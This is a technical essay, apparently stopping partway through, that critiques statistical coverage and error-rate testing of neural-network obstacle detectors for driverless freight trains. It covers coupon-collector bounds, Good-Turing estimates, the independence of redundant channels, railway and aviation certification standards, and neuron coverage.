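Suppose every packet of cereal contains one of four picture cards, each with probability 0.25, and a collector wants all four. The first packet always brings a new card, and the chance that a packet brings another falls to 3/4, 1/2 and then 1/4 as each new card is found. The collector therefore needs 1 + 4/3 + 2 + 4 packets on average, or about 8.3. Many collectors will need more, and it takes 16 packets to raise the probability of having all four cards above 0.95, to 0.96.

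Classes of images will seldom be equally likely. For ℓ classes with probabilities p₁, …, p_ℓ, let X be the number of draws until every class has appeared at least once. Its expected value is

E(X) = ∫₀^∞ (1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − e^(−pᵢx))) dx.

To see why, imagine that packets arrive at random moments, one per day on average. Cards of type i then arrive at an average rate of pᵢ per day, independently of the other types, and the probability that type i is still missing after x days is e^(−pᵢx). The product of the factors 1 − e^(−pᵢx) is therefore the probability that the set is complete after x days, and subtracting it from one gives the probability that at least one type is still missing. Integrating this probability over all x gives the expected number of days to complete the set, which equals the expected number of packets because the average rate is one per day. For four cards with probability 0.25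 each, the integral is again 8.3.

### Verification runs and a hypothetical class

Gleirscher and colleagues treat images as packets and classes as cards. They assume that the tester has a large database of images with obstacles on the track and can draw images from it independently. In each verification run, the tester draws images until every known class has appeared. If a substantial number of images fit no class, the developers retrain the network on more images, compute new classes and start again.

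The tester can also use the runs to estimate how many pictures are enough to cover the known classes with high probability. Let occ(i) be the number of the m runs that needed exactly i pictures. The fraction of runs that needed at most S pictures, (occ(1) + ... + occ(S))/m, estimates the probability that S pictures are enough. The tester picks the smallest S for which this estimate reaches a chosen level τ, such as 0.95. In the card example, that S is 16.

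Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) introduced this calculation in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* to determine whether a collection of recorded drives contains every type of traffic scenario, such as a lane change or emergency braking. They take the frequency of each type from the recordings and simulate the draws at least 1,000 times. Gleirscher and colleagues instead describe runs with actual pictures. This takes much more work, and once the class frequencies are known, a simulation gives the same answer.

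Covering the known classes doesn't show whether others exist. Both groups therefore add a hypothetical class u with probability p_u and multiply the probabilities of the known classes by (1 − p_u), so that the probabilities still sum to one. They then calculate how many draws it takes to see all ℓ + 1 classes with probability τ. If a test of this size contains no image from u, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude, at the chosen confidence level, that the original list is complete.

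Adding a fifth class, u, with probability 0.001 to the four classes with probability 0.25 each means rescaling those four probabilities to 0.24975. The probability that u is still missing after n draws is 0.999^n, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 2,995. After that many draws, the probability that any of the four common classes is missing is less than 1 in 10^370, so 2,995 draws are needed for a 95% chance of seeing all five classes. The average number of draws needed is 1,000 to see u and about 1,000.05 to see all five.

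The zero-failure bound for an error probability of 0.001 also requires 2,995 tests, or about 3/p, because both calculations solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Known classes cannot reduce this number, since any set of draws that contains all the classes also contains u. They can increase it if some are about as rare as u.

Hauer and colleagues show both effects in simulations. They used four distributions of scenario types, one derived from real driving data and three invented. The table gives the number of samples they calculated for τ = 0.95, with the zero-failure calculation added in the last row.

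| Known types | Rarest known type | New type 0.001 | New type 0.0001 | New type 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, highway | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 45, highway | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 6, city | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 30, city | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| No classes | – | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

Hauer and colleagues observe that the number of known types has little effect on the result and that the new type largely determines it when it is the rarest. In that case a one-line formula can replace the simulation, which they do not mention. They also do not explain why two entries in the last column are 11% too high. In the second city distribution, the search for a new type with probability 0.001 takes 46,007 samples, fifteen times as many as necessary, because the simulation also continues until known types with probability 0.0001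 reappear, even though the tester already knows they exist.

In one example, Hauer and colleagues have 50,000 recorded scenarios and need 46,561 to detect a new scenario type that has probability 0.0001, at τ = 0.99. They therefore call the list of types complete for anyone who does not care about rarer types. To detect a type with probability 0.00001, they would need 512,982 scenarios. Gleirscher and colleagues call the classes complete without this qualification about rarer types.

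In their version, moreover, the known classes together contain every picture that the network classifies as an obstacle, while u consists of obstacle pictures that it classifies as "no obstacle". The coupon test can therefore succeed only if the network misses no obstacle during the test, which makes it a zero-failure test. It needs at least as many images as counting errors in a random sample, which Gleirscher and colleagues had presented as less promising because it needs very many images when errors are rare. The coupon test is also unlikely to succeed, since they expect current classifiers to miss at least 2% of obstacles. At a rate of 4%, the probability of getting through even 75 obstacle pictures without a miss is below 0.05.

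### Three estimates from batches of images

The December report accepts that the network will make errors. Peleska and colleagues describe the coupon collector's problem as "of lesser importance" for their work and use it only to choose an initial sample size. Their list of classes includes classes of errors, and the test estimates three probabilities:

- that the network misses an obstacle (a false negative), with an upper confidence limit
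- that it reports an obstacle on a clear track (a false positive)
- that an image belongs to a class that nobody has found yet

The second estimate has no confidence limit because underestimating it leads only to unnecessary stops. Peleska and colleagues combine the first and third by approximating the probability of a dangerous error as the sum of the probabilities of all known false-negative classes plus the probability p* of an undiscovered class. They assume the worst by counting every image in an undiscovered class as a missed obstacle, although the network might get some of them right.

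The text describes p* both as the probability that undiscovered classes exist and as the probability that an image falls into one. Only the second can be added to an error rate, because an undiscovered class could be certain to exist and still contain only one image in a billion.

Even with the right definition, adding p* is a statistically unnecessary precaution. In a random sample of images from the operational distribution, the share of missed obstacles is an unbiased estimate of the total error rate, including errors from very rare classes. Such a class is absent from most samples and overrepresented in the few that include it. A valid confidence limit on the total error rate already accounts for this.

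For the first estimate, the tester draws w batches of q random images. If a batch misses a known class, the tester increases q and regroups the images already tested into larger batches. Let p̄ be the average share of missed obstacles per batch and σ̄ the standard deviation of that share between batches. The upper confidence limit is

p̄ + t · σ̄/√w.

The factor t comes from Student's t distribution with w − 1 degrees of freedom. It is larger when w is small, because a standard deviation estimated from a few batches is unreliable.

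The estimated error rate p̄ is the number of missed obstacles divided by the number of images, as in the black-box test, so regrouping the images does not change it. The classes do affect the size of the batches, and therefore the confidence limit.

### An invented railway with 332 classes

Peleska and colleagues illustrate the test with made-up numbers. They assume ten types of obstacle, of which at most two appear together, giving 10 single types and 45 pairs, or 55 combinations. For each combination they assume three classes of false negatives and three of false positives, so there are 165 classes of each kind. In their example, the network misses an obstacle in 2% of all images and reports a nonexistent one in another 2%. Dividing each 2% evenly among its 165 classes gives each error class a probability of about 0.00012. Correctly recognised obstacles form one further class and correctly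 recognised clear tracks another, each with probability 0.48, for a total of 332 classes.

The coupon formula gives an expected 52,617 images to cover all the classes. Leaving out the two large classes and counting only the 330 error classes gives the same number. A batch of that size would often miss a class, so Peleska and colleagues simulated larger batches and found that 90,000 images were always enough. The exact probability that 90,000 images cover every class is about 99.4%, so roughly one batch in 170 would still miss a class.

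The paper uses five batches, or 450,000 images. A simulated test gives p̄ = 0.020 and σ̄ = 0.00025. For 99.9% confidence and five batches, t is 7.173, so the margin is 7.173 × 0.00025/√5 = 0.0008. The paper reports an upper limit of 0.0209.

For the same 450,000 images, with an error rate of 2% and the same confidence, the black-box formula gives a smaller margin of 0.00065. The simulated σ̄ also happens to be low. The share of missed obstacles in batches of 90,000 should have a standard deviation of about 0.00047, which would make the margin 0.0015, more than twice the black-box figure. The margin is wider mainly because there are only five batches, which requires a t factor of 7.173 instead of the 3.09 in the black-box formula.

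The published comparison between 367,702 images for the black-box test and 450,000 for the structure-aware test also mixes two error rates. The black-box test draws only images with obstacles and estimates the share that the network misses, while the structure-aware test estimates the share of all images in which the network misses an obstacle. Half of the images in the 332-class example show a clear track, so the upper limit of 0.0209 corresponds to missing about 4.2% of obstacles, slightly above the 4% that Peleska and colleagues consider acceptable for a single detector.

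The rarest class determines the batch size, so equal probabilities make the example unusually convenient. In a real test, the initial probabilities come from the share of training and validation images in each class. A class with one out of 60,000 images has an estimated probability of 1/60,000, and a batch needs about 180,000 images for a 95% chance of including another image from that class. Several such classes would require still larger batches. The digit experiment showed that training images are also a poor guide to how often errors occur. Peleska and colleagues do replace these initial estimates once they have results from the test batches.

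### How rare a missed class must be

For the third estimate, Peleska and colleagues suppose that the final test images revealed no new class. They add a class u with probability p_u, rescale the other probabilities as before, and simulate five batches of 90,000 images for each of several values of p_u. At p_u = 10⁻⁴, all five batches contain images from u, so the real test should have found such a class. They then lower p_u until at least one batch contains no images from u, which happens in one of the five batches at 10⁻⁵. They conclude that a class the test missed must have a probability of at most 10⁻⁵, and that they can neglect it because it is much rarer than the known error classes.

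Under this criterion, the simulation stops as soon as u is absent from one batch, but in the real test u was absent from all five. If p_u is 10⁻⁵, a single batch misses the class with probability 0.41, but all five miss it with probability 0.011. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, at least one of the five batches misses it in 59% of simulations, so a search in smaller steps could easily have stopped there. The result therefore depends on the step size and on chance, and it has no confidence level.

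The zero-failure formula bounds p_u directly. If none of 450,000 images belongs to u, p_u is below 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence and below 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ at 99.9%, the confidence level Peleska and colleagues use for the error rate. Their figure has the right order of magnitude, but they could have obtained it without the simulation, the rescaling or the 332 known classes.

This formula requires the tester to fix the list of classes before drawing the images. Everything outside the list can then be treated as a single event, and the limit applies to all missing classes together. In the Bremen procedure, however, the list grows during the test. A tester who keeps adding classes and restarts the count after every discovery will eventually see a long run without a new class, partly by chance. Which classes are still missing at the end also depends on the sample, so the tester could not have named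 them in advance.

A test may miss many rare classes. For example, if four common classes share 90% of all images and a thousand rare ones have a probability of 0.0001 each, about 259 of the rare classes will have appeared after 3,000 images and 741 will not. Each missing class is ten times rarer than the 0.001 that 3,000 images can exclude, so a tester who considers only single classes would see no problem, even though the missing classes together account for 7.4% of all images.

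### Estimates from classes seen only once

A method by I. J. Good and Alan Turing estimates this total without a model of the classes or a list of them. The tester counts the classes that have appeared exactly once and divides by the number of draws. In the example, about 222 rare classes appear exactly once in 3,000 images, so the estimate is 7.4%.

One can understand the method by removing each image from the sample in turn and checking whether any remaining image belongs to the same class. The share of images for which none does is how often the rest of the sample missed an image's class. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, reports Good's account that Turing developed the idea while working on the Enigma codes during the Second World War.

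The estimate is nearly unbiased, since its average exceeds the average unseen probability by at most 1/n (recounted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Individual estimates can be further off. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case mean squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n, so the typical error is up to 1.4 percentage points for 3,000 images and 0.12 points for 450,000. It also proves that no estimator can have a worst-case mean squared error below 0.25/n, so a better estimator could reduce the typical error in the worst case by at most slightly more than a third.

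*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also gives a guarantee for finite samples, due to McAllester and Ortiz. With probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true unseen probability by at most 1/n + 2.42 · √(ln(4/γ)/n). For 450,000 images and 99.9% confidence, this is about 0.01. Even if every class in such a sample appears at least twice, so that the estimate is zero, the guarantee only limits the missing classes to about 1% of all images. The fixed-list bound from the same number of images is several hundred times tighter, so testers would do better to use one set of images to find classes and a fresh set to check the list.

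Böhme brought these estimators to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to a program to make it crash. Greybox fuzzers also observe which code each input reaches and use this to generate further inputs. Böhme compares a fuzzer to an ecologist sampling insects, where each input is an insect and its path through the program is its species. Ecologists' formulas can then estimate how many species remain unseen. One of them, Chao1, estimates this number as approximately f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The result is only a lower bound unless the very rare species are about equally common.

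In Böhme's main example, the fuzzer AFL ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library for reading JPEG images. It generated 973 million inputs, found 5,392 paths and caused no crash. The Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths was 5,408. The estimated coverage was 77.6% after 12 hours, 97.7% after a day and 99.7% after a week, so a tester could see that the last six days added only two percentage points. Coverage has to be estimated because nobody knows the total number of paths, just as nobody knows the total number of connected classes in a neural network.

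Böhme also argues that if no tested input has caused an error, the Good-Turing estimate is an upper bound on the probability of an error. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) repeats this claim. His argument splits each path into two pieces, the inputs that cause an error and the inputs that do not. If the test found no error, all the error-causing pieces are still undiscovered, so their total probability cannot exceed that of all undiscovered pieces. This argument does not require all inputs on a path to behave alike, which would be a great advantage for classes that mix right and wrong answers.

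But Good-Turing only estimates the upper bound, which is the true probability of everything undiscovered. Suppose a network errs on one image in a thousand and the tester uses four common classes. The network passes a test of 1,000 images with probability 0.37. Every class will have appeared many times, so the estimate is zero, although the error probability is 0.001. If the tester instead puts every image in its own class, each class appears once and the estimate is 100%. The estimate therefore depends on how finely the tester divides the inputs. The zero-failure bound is about 0.003 in both cases and has a confidence level.

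For a network like the one in the digit experiment, the estimate would be zero almost from the start, because nearly all images fall into five classes. This would correctly indicate that few new images will start a new connected region, but it would be no evidence that the network's answers within those regions are right.

Fuzzers add another difficulty because they change how they generate inputs in response to earlier results. After AFL had run on libjpeg-turbo for ten minutes, Böhme's extrapolation predicted that it would have executed 71.7% of the program's statements after fifteen minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because AFL had found inputs that led to new code and was generating variants of them. Eight of eleven such predictions were within one percentage point of the actual figure. Selecting images to raise a network's coverage disturbs the estimates in the same way, but using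 random images from operation does not.

Later work has tried to make the estimates more accurate or to check them. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) constructs an estimator with less bias than Good-Turing and uses an evolutionary search to find others with a lower mean squared error. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) addresses the difficulty of checking estimates such as Chao1 on real programs, where nobody can determine by analysis how much code is reachable. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that earlier results apply only to the total probability of everything unseen. For a railway, this total is more useful than the probability of each missing class, unless one missing class is much more dangerous than the others.

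A different approach estimates how bad the worst undiscovered case could be. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) does this for fuzzers that search for large differences in behaviour. It treats the largest difference found so far as the maximum of many random variables and fits a distribution for such maxima to estimate the risk of a larger one in later steps. This uses the size of each observation, which class counts ignore, but the result depends on how well the fitted distribution describes the extreme cases. A fit to only a few extreme observations also has high variance.

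Peleska and colleagues discuss another method that needs no classes, subset sampling by Weijing Shi and colleagues. It places the set of errors inside a series of larger and larger sets, each defined by a weaker error threshold. The error probability is the probability of the largest set multiplied by the conditional probabilities that an input in one set is also in the next smaller one. Three factors of 0.01, for example, give an error probability of one in a million, but each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample. Peleska and colleagues object that the method ignores the network's structure and that nobody needs the error probabilities near 10⁻¹² for which Shi and colleagues designed it. The first objection matters only if knowing the structure would improve the estimate, which their own example does not show. The second is reasonable for detectors that miss 4% of obstacles.

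*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing in a way that suits classifiers better. It studies the coverage of deployed machine learning systems and applies its method to sensor devices. The method sets a minimum number of examples per state and estimates the total probability of all states that fall short of it, not just those that never appeared in the data. Something like this is needed when a class contains both right and wrong answers, because one correctly classified image is weak evidence about the rest of the class. The Bremen test requires only one image per class in each batch.

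### Uses for the known classes

The known classes do not tighten the bound, but they may have other uses, most obviously diagnosis. In the 332-class example, each class of false negatives should supply about 55 of the 450,000 images. If one supplied 500, the developers would know which kind of picture to add to the training data. A plain error count would show only that the network makes too many mistakes, although the developers could also sort the missed pictures by eye.

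The classes could also help testers decide which images to label. A program can determine an image's connected region without knowing the correct answer, so testers could run the network on unlabelled recordings and look for regions with few labelled examples. If none of 300,000 independent frames falls outside the regions already tested, then at 95% confidence, fewer than one frame in 100,000 will do so in service. Checking these frames would take about 25 hours of processor time at 0.3 seconds each, the speed reported for small digit images. Neither Bremen paper proposes this method. A simpler way to reduce labelling is to label only the images that the network classifies as "no obstacle", since missed obstacles can occur only among these. In the example, they are half of the images.

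A test is clearly unfinished while new classes keep appearing, but it isn't necessarily finished when they stop, because errors may still turn up within the known classes.

Peleska and colleagues emphasize the argument to a certifier most, since they doubt that anyone can justify treating the images in a black-box test as independent. The same objection applies to their own test, because it also begins with randomly selected images, the t formula requires independent batches, and the simulation of u assumes that each image has the same chance of belonging to it.

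If the database contains no picture of a fallen tree, the network may overlook every fallen tree on the line, even if five batches cover all 332 classes and the simulation limits the probability of any missed class to 10⁻⁵. That limit applies to images drawn from the database, where fallen trees have probability zero. Hauer and colleagues warn of the same problem with recorded drives, where collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. Artificial variants make this problem easy to overlook. If developers turn 1,000 photographs into 450,000 test images, the formulas treat them as 450,000 independent observations, although they show only the obstacles in the original photographs and whatever the developers thought of adding.

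## An obstacle detector for driverless freight trains

Besides the error probability of a trained network, a railway's safety case must include how often a train will run towards an obstacle that its detector has missed. Gleirscher and colleagues calculated this rate for a proposed detector in June 2023, and Peleska and colleagues revised the calculation in the first part of their December report. The result depends much more on whether several classifiers miss the same obstacle than on how accurate each one is.

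The detector is meant for freight trains with no driver or other staff on board. Unlike existing driverless metros, which run on closed lines, these trains would use ordinary lines, where people and animals can get onto the track. The signalling system keeps other trains away, so the detector only has to find unexpected objects such as people, fallen trees or cars on a level crossing. Peleska and colleagues limit the speed to 120 km/h because nobody has published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains.

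### Six channels and four voters

The detector consists of three modules with two channels each. Every channel has its own camera, processor and power supply, and independently detects obstacles. In each module, one channel uses a trained neural network and the other uses conventional image-processing software, although a second, differently trained network could replace that software. A component called a voter combines the two channels' results. To be safe, it reports an obstacle if either channel does, and passes on the shorter distance if their estimates differ. If the channels disagree for long, it reports a failure.

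A fourth voter compares the three modules and triggers an emergency stop as soon as they disagree. Apart from rare hardware and voter faults, an obstacle therefore goes undetected only if all six channels miss it. Conventional software chooses whether to slow down, stop normally or use the emergency brakes, so only perception depends on machine learning.

This caution causes false alarms. In the invented example with 332 classes, the network reports a nonexistent obstacle in 4% of the images of clear track. If all six channels had this error rate and their errors were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm on 22% of such images. The hazard model assumes ten images per second, so the voters would have to ignore brief alarms or the train would keep stopping. But then they would also ignore a brief correct warning from a single channel, even though the hazard calculation counts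 such a warning as enough to detect an obstacle.

### From the error probability to the hazard rate

Gleirscher and colleagues set the tolerable hazard rate at 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one overlooked obstacle in 1,140 years of continuous running. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand trains running continuously would overlook about one obstacle in a little over a year. The rate corresponds to safety integrity level 3, the second highest of four. They consider it sufficient because a collision between a freight train and an obstacle endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train. Trains carrying dangerous goods may need a driver. The figure comes from research projects because the European railway standards did not yet cover this degree of automation.

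The calculation assumes two events per day in which the track ahead is blocked or the images are badly degraded. If each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04, and the channels fail independently, both channels of a module miss it with probability 0.04² = 0.0016, and three modules all miss it with probability 0.0016³. Multiplying by 2/24 converts these probabilities into hourly rates. The table adds two arrangements that Peleska and colleagues discuss without giving figures.

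| Arrangement | Probability of missing an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| One module | 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules, both must agree | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules, majority decides | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules, all must agree | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Only the last arrangement meets the target, and it does so by a factor of almost 300. Peleska and colleagues would like to switch to majority voting eventually, because it would cause fewer unnecessary stops. The error probability of each channel would first have to fall to about 0.025.

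The June paper gave one module's hazard rate as 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is roughly what the calculation gives for one event per day instead of two. The December report corrected it to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The mistake did not affect the result for three modules.

Both publications use a Markov model, which describes the detector as a set of states with rates of moving between them. The model includes faults in the sensors, wiring and voters, but Gleirscher and colleagues found these insignificant compared with classification errors. It treats each event as a single decision, although an approaching train's cameras would photograph an obstacle many times. Later pictures may be easier to classify because the obstacle looks larger, but by then the train has less distance left to brake.

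The value of 0.04 is an assumption. Gleirscher and colleagues inferred from published failure rates that neither type of channel currently has an error probability below 0.02, and chose 0.04 as an example. Railway industry experts confirmed that the model's input values were plausible. In a real certification, the greybox test is meant to supply a measured value for the neural channel. For the conventional channel, Peleska and colleagues propose a similar test that groups images into equivalence classes by the path they follow through the program.

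If the six channels failed independently, their error probabilities would hardly need to be measured precisely, because the detector would meet its target with any error probability up to about 0.10 per channel. Raising the value from 0.04 to 0.042 would increase the hazard rate only from 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. But if the channels tend to miss the same obstacles, even a perfect estimate for each channel does not determine how often all six fail together.

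### Different reasons and simultaneous errors

Separate cameras and power supplies make it unlikely that hardware faults affect both channels of a module at once. Fog, snow and sandstorms can obscure the view of all the cameras, but Peleska and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect that its images are shapeless or noisy and report a failure. Both channels could still fail together if they evaluate a usable image in a similar way.

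To exclude this possibility, Peleska and colleagues propose a test based on explanations. An algorithm by Sun and colleagues identifies the pixels that led a channel to its answer, and the tester records them as a grid of zeros and ones. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two channels' grids are related, by comparing how often combinations of values occur with how often they would occur if the grids were unrelated. If the grids are related, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If not, Peleska and colleagues conclude that the channels also miss obstacles independently, so their error probabilities can be multiplied. In their example, one channel recognises a vehicle by its wheels and the other by its radiator grill.

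This conclusion does not follow, because the same conditions can make an image difficult for both channels even if they use different pixels. Snow may cover both the wheels and the grill, and poor light makes both harder to see. Suppose one obstacle image in ten is difficult, and each channel misses 31% of the difficult images and 1% of the others. Each channel's overall error probability is still 0.04. Even if the channels fail independently on every individual image, both channels of a module miss an obstacle with probability 0.0097, six times the assumed value. All six channels miss it with probability 0.000089, which gives a hazard rate of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the target.

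The test could also reject a good pair of channels. If both channels work properly, their explanations will usually lie on the obstacle. When the obstacle is on the left of the picture, both explanations will usually be on the left too, so the grids are related because both channels are right. Even a picture as small as an MNIST digit also has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible grids, far too many for a table of combinations. The tester would have to sort them into a few categories first, and the result would depend on the categories chosen.

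Testing the errors themselves would be simpler. On 100,000 obstacle images, each channel of a module should miss about 4,000, and if the misses are independent, both channels should miss about 160 of the images. In the example with difficult images, both would miss about 970. This comparison is a black-box test because it requires only the answers and the labels.

Researchers made this kind of comparison for ordinary software in the 1980s. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a program and letting them vote, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 programs, written by students at two American universities from the same specification for part of an anti-missile system. The students did not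 discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests on each program and checked the results against another version that had already undergone several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. Yet two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level and stressed that the reason for a simultaneous failure does not matter in operation.

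One shared mistake is especially relevant to the pixel test. The programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. Some programmers checked whether the angle between the points was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Because their programs used different algorithms, this mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, but the first failed whenever the second did. So programs that compute their answers in different ways can still fail on the same inputs.

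Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one application, with programs of up to about a thousand lines, and they did not claim that the result applies to all software. Proponents of the voting approach criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A neural network and a conventional image-processing program also differ more than two Pascal programs written to the same specification. But the train needs three networks, and their developers may well train them on some of the same pictures, since suitable pictures of railway obstacles are scarce. The experiment is therefore a good reason to measure simultaneous errors in the detector, though it does not show how many to expect.

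The hazard rate of a single module is about 1,333 times the tolerable rate, so if more than one in 1,333 module failures (about 0.075%) affected all three modules, the detector would exceed the tolerable rate even if all other failures were independent. Peleska and colleagues also suggest using radar or laser sensors in some modules, which would remove some common causes of failure, such as poor light. Simultaneous failures from the remaining causes would still have to stay below that share.

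Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at extremely high levels of reliability. The train is a more favourable case because it meets only two obstacles or degraded views a day. To meet the target, the complete detector must miss fewer than 1.2 in a million of them. By the zero-failure bound, testing it on about 2.5 million independent obstacle scenes without a miss would establish this at 95% confidence, with no assumption about the channels. That is roughly 11 times the number of obstacle images in the 332-class example, and every scene would have to include the inputs of all six channels. Collecting so many realistic scenes would be hard, but the test would directly address the failure that matters, which is a miss by the complete detector.

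### Why the railway standards are not enough

European railways certify safety-critical equipment under EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129. According to Peleska and colleagues, as of 2023 none of these standards explained how to verify a component whose behaviour depends on training data. EN 50129 also accepts redundancy as a safety argument only against random hardware faults. A backup can keep working when a component fails at random, but if a trained network misses an obstacle in a certain image, it will miss it every time, and so will an identical copy. The standards therefore provide no basis for multiplying error probabilities to reduce the detector's from 0.04 to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰.

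Elsewhere, Peleska and colleagues do cite a rule from EN 50129 to argue that the design need not detect a simultaneous failure of all three modules, because each module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. If the standard's provisions on redundancy apply only to random hardware faults, this rule does little to justify leaving simultaneous perception errors undetected.

They therefore add two other standards, ISO 21448 and ANSI/UL 4600. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers dangers that arise even when a system's hardware and software work exactly as designed, for instance because the training data were incomplete. ANSI/UL 4600 requires developers to identify the hazards that autonomy creates, define the product's operating conditions, and argue that each step from sensing to braking keeps the risk acceptable. Both standards allow a safety argument to include the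 remaining errors of a trained network. But those errors are not necessarily independent, and ANSI/UL 4600 sets no numerical hazard rates.

### What current guidance asks about coverage

Peleska and colleagues list the evidence that a detector would need under ANSI/UL 4600. The network must have acceptable error rates, be trained and tested on diverse images, reach correct answers for the right reasons, and give the same answer when an image changes slightly. They also call for a finite set of equivalence classes, but they don't require tests to activate a minimum share of neurons. They recommend testing based on structural coverage only as a preliminary search for adversarial examples, which are pairs of similar images where the network gets one right and the other wrong.

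Airbus leads the project behind their report, and they hope to apply the method to aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically. Structural coverage is an established part of software testing in aviation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer object in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network. The objection applies to code coverage, but not to criteria that count a neuron as covered only when its output passes a threshold.

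EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024 as preliminary guidance. Under this guidance, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, applicants must test the trained model on independent data that reflect operating conditions, give quantified bounds on how well it generalises, and show that it is robust to small disturbances. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no target for neuron coverage.

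In 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover systems that assist people or work together with them. The article also describes a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would adapt the general framework to different areas of aviation. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA added that assurance effort should match both the safety risk and how far people rely on the system.

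The American regulator, the FAA, starts from individual projects. Collins Aerospace, for example, developed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing compliance. The FAA has also named six properties that applicants should turn into requirements, including expected error, level of confidence, sensitivity to changes in the input, and data completeness. Data completeness means that the data must cover the range of valid inputs, and this coverage of the input space does not require the tester to look at any neurons.

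A joint European and American standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, was still a draft when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote. They expected a first version in mid-2026 that would cover only the less critical assurance levels, C and D, because the working group had not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also postponed guidance on more autonomous systems. A detector on a train with no staff on board would be closer to these postponed cases than to the altitude adviser, whose recommendations a pilot can ignore.

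## Counting activated neurons in tests of driving software

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output passes a threshold for at least one test input. To measure it, a tester only has to run the test and record each neuron's output. It counts neurons directly, whereas a test can reach all the connected classes of the Bremen method and still leave some neurons inactive. Researchers have used neuron coverage since 2017, both to search for errors and to judge how thorough a test is. The second use assumes that tests with higher coverage are better at revealing errors, which later experiments mostly contradict.

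### DeepXplore and DeepTest

Pei and colleagues introduced the measure with *DeepXplore* (2017), a tool that compares several networks trained for the same task. It alters an input until the networks disagree, while also trying to activate neurons that earlier inputs left inactive. When two classifiers give different answers for an image, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the image. But the tool can't find a mistake that all the networks share, and Knight and Leveson's experiment showed how often separately written programs fail on the same inputs.

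Huang and colleagues describe neuron coverage as a variant of statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that a test executes. Pei and colleagues compared it with line coverage, the share of lines in the networks' Python code that ten random inputs execute, and concluded that neuron coverage is a much better measure of how comprehensive a test is. Neuron coverage does vary more than line coverage, which is always close to 100%. The complete MNIST test set of 10,000 images reached a neuron coverage of 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% in three digit classifiers. This variation makes neuron coverage more useful only if it tracks the quality of the test.

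Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to self-driving cars with a tool called DeepTest. They tested three networks that compute a steering angle from camera images. These networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had finished second, third and sixth in a public competition run by the online school Udacity. DeepTest uses the formula

neuron coverage = number of activated neurons / total number of neurons.

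It scales each neuron's output relative to the rest of the layer and counts the neuron as activated if the result exceeds 0.2. For a convolutional neuron, it uses the average over all positions in the image, which can hide local responses. A neuron that outputs 1 at the 2% of positions showing a pedestrian and 0 everywhere else has an average of only 0.02, so it will probably count as inactive.

*DeepXplore* calls its method "whitebox" in its subtitle, while Tian and colleagues call DeepTest "gray-box". *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reserves "white-box" for criteria that require the network's weights or gradients. In this usage, neuron coverage is greybox, like 73% of the criteria surveyed in the paper.

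### Similar coverage as an equivalence class

Tian and colleagues explicitly present neuron coverage as a way to partition the input space. They assume that a network behaves similarly for all inputs with similar neuron coverage, so they treat those inputs as one equivalence class.

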